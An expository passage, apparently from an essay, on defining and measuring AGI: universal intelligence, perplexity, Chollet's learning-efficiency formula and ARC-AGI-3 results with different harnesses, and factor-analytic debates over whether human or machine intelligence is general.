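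Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive version, the anytime test, in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). The agent acts in a series of environments, which become more complex when it does well and simpler when it does badly. The tester can stop at any time and get a score, though a longer test gives a better estimate. Random behaviour earns zero on average, so an agent no longer gets credit for being in an environment where rewards are easy to get. The environments must also keep responding to what the agent does, which excludes traps where one wrong move rules out any later reward, the kind of environment that Leike and Hutter later used against AIXI. The tester must still choose a language for generating the environments, and that choice affects which kinds turn up most often. Legg and Veness made a separate attempt to turn the definition into a test in *An Approximation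 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and acknowledged that this was not straightforward.

### Whether all claims of AGI are relative

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies a similar analysis to AGI itself. For Majumdar, a claim that a system is AGI is incomplete unless it specifies a family of tasks, the probability of each task, how performance is scored, and the resources the system may use, such as computing power, memory and time. The system is AGI relative to those choices if it meets set thresholds for several properties, including breadth, adaptivity, transfer of skills between tasks, and robustness. Majumdar derives four kinds of result from these assumptions.

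One claim is that no notion of AGI is independent of the distribution of tasks. This follows almost directly from making the distribution part of the definition, and agents A and B illustrate it. But the choice of distribution doesn't always matter. In a limited family of tasks, such as those that make up office jobs, one system may be better than another at every task, and it will then rank higher under any distribution of those tasks.

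Majumdar also argues that a system can lose its status as AGI after an arbitrarily small change in the distribution, if the change shifts weight to a "cliff set" of tasks that the system fails. Suppose the threshold is 95% and a system succeeds on 95.1% of tasks. Moving 0.2% of the weight to tasks that it always fails reduces this to 94.9%. The system loses the label, although its ability has hardly changed. If "small" means that little probability has moved, the success rate cannot fall by more than the amount moved. The result is more worrying if "small" means that the tasks themselves have changed slightly, for instance through rewording. A system could then fail most of the new tasks, but testers have to find out whether a particular system is that fragile.

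The third result rules out unlimited transfer between families of tasks when resources are finite. People have finite resources too, so this limit isn't specific to machines.

The last result is about certification. According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Majumdar argues that being an AGI is a behavioural property that only some programs have, so no computable procedure can certify every AGI and nothing else. This also applies to an AI system that tries to certify itself, and Majumdar concludes that plans for self-improvement that rely on such certification are ill-posed.

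The theorem rules out a perfect general procedure, but most people need much less than that. No program can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers prove that particular sorting programs do. Good evidence can also be enough for a developer who doesn't need certainty. For example, a system that succeeds on at most 99% of tasks has less than a 5% chance of passing all of 300 randomly chosen ones.

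Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI that don't depend on any distribution are "not false but undefined". This seems right about claims that cover all possible tasks. Those tasks include problems that no computer can solve, and if someone restricts the tasks, the content of the claim lies mostly in the restriction. But most people who discuss AGI have a narrower range of tasks in mind, and it is reasonable to ask them to describe it.

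### Prediction as a yardstick

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed comparing models from different developers by their perplexity, a very general measure that AI companies can already compute. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards training a predictor on a very large body of data as the main source of modern AI's intelligence.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of 1/2, a compression program could store that token in one bit. If the probability were 1/8, storing it would take three bits. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. The model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of equally likely options, so a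 model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing a coin toss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to resolve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures, in which loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling about seven times faster.

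Prediction avoids one of the problems with universal intelligence, because, as Leike and Hutter point out, changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors to an ideal predictor's total. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can recover from a bad start, whereas an agent may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. This also means perplexity doesn't directly test whether a system can act. Legg and Hutter had raised a similar doubt about text compression as a test of intelligence, since a young child knows a lot about dealing with the world, but little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

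Someone still has to choose the text, much as someone has to choose a reference machine. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Because each company measures loss on its own code, only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that even on the same text, scores can differ because models divide it into tokens differently. If two models each compress a passage to 300 bits, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses are 1.2 and 1.5 bits per token, although they predict the passage equally well. These problems should be fixable, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing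 proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

Kaplan's more serious objection is that loss measures a model after its first stage of training and ignores the next one, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal index of capability:

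| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores lower on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

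Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of how much a model's loss fails to measure. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) estimates that reasoning models with the same perplexity improved on a different index 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for perplexity on code and on web text, though Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

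Pachocki wants to use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set limits that companies would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such limits would give companies a reason to make their models' scores look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

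Even an honestly obtained score on a shared text would not show whether a model was AGI. Pachocki himself lists the gap between perplexity and more practical evaluations as a problem, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, but researchers learned this only by giving them those problems.

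## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Universal intelligence and perplexity both measure what a finished system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. A developer can lower a language model's perplexity by training it on more text, or help a chess program win more games by building in more knowledge of chess. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that such improvements are poor evidence of intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system learns. His definition led to a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. The best AI systems scored below 1% on the third test in March 2026 and nearly 100% in September.

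### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet wrote that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge lets developers give a system any level of skill at a task, though the system may be no better at handling anything new. In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with many other things. A chess program may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for other tasks. Chollet concluded that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence in a machine is skill at learning a broad range of new tasks.

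Chollet used this to answer a common complaint that critics of AI tend to stop regarding an ability as intelligent once a machine has it. He thought the complaint confused a process with its product, because the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who created it. Block had made a similar point about his lookup machine's puns.

Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in learning new skills over some range of tasks. This efficiency is relative to the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond that experience.

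### The formula and two learners

The formal version of the definition separates a learner from what it learns. During training, the learner produces a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities for one task, which a tester then tries on new situations. If the task is a video game, the learner is the training procedure and the skill program is the finished player. The definition attributes intelligence to the training procedure, not to the skilled player it produces.

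For a range of tasks T and possible courses of training C, the formula is:

I = Avg_T [ ω · θ · Σ_C p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, ω is the value of solving it, and p(C) is the probability of a particular course of training. The sum includes only courses that lead to a solution, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses credit. The other three quantities use Kolmogorov complexity, and Chollet expresses each relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

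- P, for priors, is the share of that program that the learner's initial state already supplies.
- E, for experience, adds up the relevant information in each step of training that is still new to the learner.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing when someone combines the learner's initial state with the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

Chollet illustrates the last quantity with points on a line. Suppose the training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if above zero", but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Legg and Hutter reward agents for preferring the simplest pattern that fits, but Chollet thinks that preparing for an uncertain future can require keeping information that this pattern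 leaves out.

Suppose two learners start with the same priors and reach the same skill on one task, but one learns faster. Value and skill are both set to 1. The table also includes a third system, whose engineers built in the complete solution.

| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
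| Ready-made solution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner is twice as intelligent as the slow one by this measure. If the fast learner had learned enough after ten lessons but sat through ninety more, Chollet wouldn't count the extra lessons against it, because they contained nothing new to it. The ready-made system scores zero however well it performs. Block's lookup machine would also score close to zero, though it gets full credit under Legg and Hutter's measure.

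Like universal intelligence, the formula is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine, and someone has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet openly accepts that choice. He ties his measure to tasks that matter to people and doesn't present it as the only correct definition.

A newer problem is where to draw the line between knowledge and the ability to learn. Chollet counts an inborn grasp of objects and space as priors, but he regards inborn strategies for turning experience into knowledge as intelligence itself. He concedes that the distinction is subjective, since the brain's machinery for navigation could go on either side. A person's score would therefore depend on how that machinery is classified, even if their abilities stayed the same.

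### Adaptation and the artificial scientist

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". His book *A General Theory of Intelligence* contrasts a fixed program with the human mind, where experience creates most of the links between problems and solutions. A person may therefore solve the same problem differently a year later. A conventional sorting program never changes its method and already has all the knowledge it needs, so it isn't intelligent in this sense.

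AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, presumably isn't intelligent by Wang's definition either, because it relies on unlimited computation. Chollet's formula falls between universal intelligence and Wang's definition. It lowers a learner's score for using information but not for using computing power, time or energy, though he mentions all of these as possible additions. A machine that thought for a thousand years before each move would score no lower for it, but would hardly be coping with limited resources. Wang's short definition, however, gives no way to calculate whether one system is twice as intelligent as another.

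Both definitions give little credit for being good at something. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad notion reduces to it. An elderly surgeon who is slow to learn new software may still show great intelligence in a difficult operation. Chollet could reply that the operation also involves adapting to the unexpected, but people surely also admire the surgeon's knowledge.

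*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) also treats intelligence as adaptation, but describes AGI as an artificial scientist. This is a much higher bar, because a scientist has to find out things that no teacher knows, while a quick child can adapt to new circumstances with little knowledge and few resources, and learn games from a handful of examples.

### From still puzzles to games without instructions

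Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system, but it gives some guidance for designing a test. The tasks should be new to everyone, allow little practice, and need only knowledge that all the test-takers share. Chollet based the shared knowledge on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that says people are born with assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Words, arrows and pictures of cats are unsuitable because people have to learn what they mean.

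In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published with the paper, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third test, reports that people took about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did poorly until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, take people about five minutes, and that year's winning contest entry solved 24%. Scores on both tests are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

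ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. In one game, the player must discover that one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. Luck may be enough to win the first level, but later levels combine everything the player has learned.

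The designers wanted each game to be new even to someone who had played the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. Only 25 of the games are public. The rest are harder, and the designers deliberately gave them different rules.

### What the human baseline measures

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for up to half an hour, and successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. A game could enter the benchmark if at least two of the ten completed every level. ARC Prize can therefore say that humans can solve 100% of the games even if most people failed many of them.

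The score depends on how many actions a system needs the first time it plays a game. For each level the system completes, ARC Prize divides the human number of actions by the system's number and squares the result. If the human number is 10, a system that takes 20 actions gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops a system at five times the human number of actions, when completing the level would earn only 4%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more.

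The human number is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so those who gave up don't affect it. A score of 100% means matching a typical successful player. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The private games are harder, so the average tester would presumably do worse on them.

Actions in the game are a reasonable stand-in for experience in Chollet's formula, but nothing in the score corresponds to priors. The designers tried to make everything beyond core knowledge useless in the games, but that doesn't measure what a system already knows. The score also doesn't count thinking between moves.

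### The results of 2026

At launch, the best model on the official leaderboard scored 0.5%. The table shows how later models did on private games. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes in its replies. Its "Provider Adapter" harness, added for GPT-6 Astra, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the three newest models' scores with the standard harness.

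| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The early failures involved more than perception. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two models. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by the fourth move and detected the paint by the sixth, but it never combined these observations into a plan. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus completed the first level after wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character, then never recovered on the second level, which required the real rule. Finishing a level is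 therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the game, which is a good reason to give the later levels more weight.

GPT-6 Astra was much better at forming a usable theory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation it invented as it played, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Frontier models that grasped a game's rules generally played it about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

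People are still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula doesn't include this difference, but it might matter a good deal to Wang, who cares about limited resources.

### Whether memory is part of the system

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, but 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. Which score describes its intelligence depends on whether the test should also measure the software that manages its memory.

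OpenAI had raised this issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could hardly play these games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarises a long history. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

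ARC Prize has good reasons to distrust harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but in a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence in such a system may come from the people who designed the harness. To demonstrate the danger, ARC Prize released a "harness" that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A common harness also makes it easier to compare companies, as ARC Prize said in response to OpenAI, according to The Decoder.

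Contest entries show how much careful engineering can add. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran on a single graphics card with no internet access and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used a freely available model and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts for each game. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so the model alone doesn't account for the score.

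But memory is a general ability, not a trick for solving puzzles, and Chollet explicitly includes it in his definition of intelligence. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, and a person who lost every thought after each action would probably do badly too. OpenAI's two settings contain no hints about the games, and the company uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The *ARC-AGI-3* report itself predicts that good general ideas from harnesses will become part of commercial models, as happened when outside researchers' work on step-by-step reasoning led to o1.

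A common harness isn't entirely neutral either. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness and loses to it by about two with the Provider Adapter. One company may have trained its model to write better notes, while the other relied on hidden reasoning that the standard harness discards.

General-purpose memory that comes with a product should therefore count as part of the system, but strategies that someone wrote for these particular games should not. By this standard, 99.9% is the better measure of how well Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, while 62.7% measures how well it manages with written notes alone. The 62.7% score is still useful, partly because outsiders can read the notes but not the hidden reasoning.

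Scores should be compared over time only within one kind of harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score, and probably above the average human tester's, if OpenAI's estimate of 48% on the easier public games is about right.

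### Practice on similar puzzles

Unlike memory software, which affects what a system can do during the test, training on similar puzzles affects what it already knows when the test starts. Chollet set out to exclude skill gained from this kind of training.

A developer can do this without seeing the private puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 report describes a method in which a model invents puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After the model has trained on millions of these puzzles, little in the real test may be new to it. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not companies intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's codes for green (3) and magenta (6), though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This is strong evidence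 that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much the exposure helped.

Practice on imitations can make a system look more efficient on ARC-AGI-3 by leaving it less to learn. Suppose such practice raises the fast learner's priors from 0.1 to 0.6, lowers the difficulty from 0.5 to 0.2, and halves the experience it needs from 0.4 to 0.2. Under the formula, its intelligence score falls from 1.0 to 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25. But its ARC-AGI-3 score would rise, because it now needs fewer actions to learn the game.

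Very narrow training can produce some skill. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard. A model that small presumably can't do much else.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, because its private games use different rules from the public ones. ARC Prize also reports official scores only for systems that, as far as it can tell, nobody has specially prepared for the test. It can't fully verify this, and its account of Astra's results doesn't settle whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. Many human testers presumably had relevant experience too, from playing video games. Some familiarity can also hurt performance, as when GPT-5.5 misidentified the game it was playing as Breakout.

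If Astra had trained on imitations of the games, its score would be weaker evidence that it learns new skills efficiently, but it would still be evidence. Astra had to discover the particular rules of 55 games that its developers had not seen, and it did so in few moves. This is good evidence that it learns new games of this kind efficiently. It is weaker evidence that Astra would learn a new craft or a new kind of office work as efficiently, because practice on grid games could help it much more with similar games than with other skills. Testing Astra on unfamiliar tasks in a completely different format would help to show whether its efficiency extends beyond such games.

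### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Many skills that people acquire, such as managing a team or bringing up a child, lack these features.

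The foundation had also said at the launch that beating the test would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the result. Its definition of AGI requires the ability to learn any human skill, and a system could pass any finite set of tests without having that ability. One clear failure can refute a claim to AGI, but OpenAI's experiment shows that a harness can cause failures, so they need careful interpretation too.

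*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that every version of ARC Prize's test is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Tasks chosen this way are useful for finding weaknesses in AI, but they can't show how people and machines compare overall. Someone could also assemble tasks that are easy for AI and hard for humans. As long as machines and people have different strengths, designers will probably be able to find another test that machines fail, even if machines learn most things faster than people do.

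The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. This is close to Bennett's artificial scientist. Faisal reports that the organisers see the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration, in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Most people will never prove a major theorem or invent anything as important, so a test of invention could easily demand more than ARC Prize's definition of AGI does. To test for AGI as ARC Prize defines it, ARC-AGI-4 would need tasks in which ordinary people regularly come up with something new.

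## Whether any intelligence, human or machine, is general

ARC Prize's definition of AGI uses the range of human skills as its standard for generality. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects that human intelligence is not general either. Whether his objection matters depends on what "general" means. Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a statistical pattern in people's test scores. In AI, "general" usually means broad, but some writers use it to mean unlimited.

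### The *g* factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that later research has confirmed this across many populations and sets of tests. A single dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. Different sets of tests give almost the same dimension, with correlations above 0.95, and this dimension helps predict educational attainment, job performance and health.

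Factor analysis treats each score as the sum of a part that depends on a common factor, *g*, and a part specific to the test:

score on test j = λ_j · g + s_j

The loading, λ_j, is the correlation between the test and *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. A researcher sees only these correlations and calculates the loadings from them. Here 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of vocabulary's loading, so *g* accounts for 64% of the variation in vocabulary scores. The figures for arithmetic and puzzles are 49% and 36%, and the average of the three is about 50%.

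Three tests can't show whether one factor is enough, because some set of three loadings will usually fit any three positive correlations. A fourth test, such as a memory test, provides a check. If its loading is 0.5, its correlation with puzzles should be 0.30. A much higher figure would suggest that memory and puzzles share something besides *g*.

Even when one factor fits perfectly, it need not correspond to a single mechanism. For example, three unrelated mental processes, A, B and C, might vary equally between people. One test depends on A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so every correlation is 0.5. Factor analysis finds a common factor with a loading of about 0.71 on every test, although no process contributes to all three tests.

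Process overlap theory explains *g* roughly as the result of different tests drawing on overlapping sets of processes, such as those that control attention. According to mutualism, abilities instead help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier and also helps with written arithmetic problems. Abilities that began as unrelated therefore become correlated. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric *g*, the well-established statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain the pattern but whose existence is disputed.

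Neither kind of *g* measures breadth. If everyone had identical abilities, test scores would have no differences to correlate, and *g* would disappear without anyone becoming less versatile. Conversely, a set of machines that could only add and spell would have a strong common factor if those better at adding were also better at spelling.

### A common factor in AI scores

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor behind ten common benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed newer scores, from July 2026, that included four "economic" benchmarks, which stand in for paid work or multi-step tasks. A standard statistical check again supported only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did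 not form a separate one.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation on the main dimension | After adjusting for release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Zhu's percentages are shares of the variation the benchmarks have in common, while the others are shares of the total variation. Zhu also counts the same model more than once if it has several reasoning settings.

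A single factor approximates models' benchmark scores well, but adding more factors improves predictions. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically reliable with the best-fitting methods. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how more than 4,000 models did on individual questions, and found that a general factor plus one for each benchmark gave better predictions than a general factor alone.

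The number of factors also depends on the rule for when to stop adding them. As Zhu notes, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used a more permissive rule and found eight. An earlier study of 29 models, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

### Why models are not like a sample of people

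Correlations between AI scores partly reflect when the models were released. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary in a group of children aged three to fifteen because both increase with age. Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove this effect by adjusting scores for release date. The main dimension became weaker but remained dominant. The size of the change is uncertain, since Zhu's 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Newer models also really are better, so the adjustment removes some real progress too.

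Many models are also closely related. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on public leaderboards are modified or merged versions of a few base models. Counting them separately makes the sample look larger and more representative than it is. Even unrelated developers train on much of the same internet text.

Another difference is that developers deliberately improve their models on the abilities that benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

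Epoch AI, a research organisation, found some evidence for the contingent explanation. The main dimension in its data captured about half the variation. Models scored highly on a second, weaker dimension if they were good at acting on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models took the top five places on this second dimension. This probably reflects Anthropic's priorities, and suggests that its work on coding agents did not automatically make the models exceptional at mathematics. But the second dimension was borderline significant, and the analysis dates from around the release of Gemini 3.

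A test may also measure different things in people and models. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version when they had to remember their moves, and about 0.98 across the test when they had a record of them. The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard pictures. The test therefore seems to have mainly measured memory in people, but the ability to use available information in models. Newer models may do better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, a common factor among models need not be the human *g*.

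### The argument against AGI

LeCun's objection doesn't depend on factor analysis. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper that he co-wrote with Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, argues that AGI is a poor goal for the field. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution specialised people for tasks that mattered to their survival. They cannot do, or learn to do, most other tasks well.
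2. No system with finite resources can be good at every task.
3. If "general" means good at every task, AGI is therefore infeasible.
4. If "general" means having the range of a person, the definition is inconsistent, because people are not general.
5. The field should therefore replace AGI with a goal that accepts specialisation.

Another complaint is that some definitions are impossible to assess. Goldfeder and colleagues think a definition based on performance would require an ever-growing list of benchmarks, whereas one based on learning has an obvious measure, which is how fast a system learns.

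Their main example of human limits is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he seems good at chess only because other people are worse, and that an ordinary computer can beat him easily. They add that many animals have abilities people lack, such as echolocation.

The chess example shows that people fall well short of the best possible play, not that their abilities are narrow. Echolocation is a better example because most people lack it altogether, but it shows only that the range of human abilities has gaps. That range could still be very broad.

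### General or universal

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to an earlier version of LeCun's argument, in which LeCun had called human generality "simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers that can carry out any computation), so in principle they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

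Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. The researchers doubt it is obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if they are, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

This is a good answer to the point about Turing machines. An old home computer with unlimited memory could run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Being able to run a program is also very different from being able to discover it.

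Hassabis's other argument is stronger. He finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. Some human abilities evidently work far outside the conditions in which they evolved, even though evolution may have specialised people for survival. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan gives more everyday examples in Scientific American. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and basic programming, which he says was out of the question for people a few hundred years ago.

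Lupyan uses these examples to question general intelligence. He disputes that *g* is a real feature of the mind and regards IQ tests as snapshots of a culture's values and conditions. Children today can program because societies have accumulated knowledge and changed what they teach, not necessarily because they are more intelligent than their ancestors. This is a reasonable warning against treating a test score as a timeless measure of ability. But the children's ability to program also shows how much the same kind of brain can learn, which counts against the first premise.

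The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. This is a good reason to doubt that any mind could be best at everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that one mind could be good at many things, since most adults can both learn and plan.

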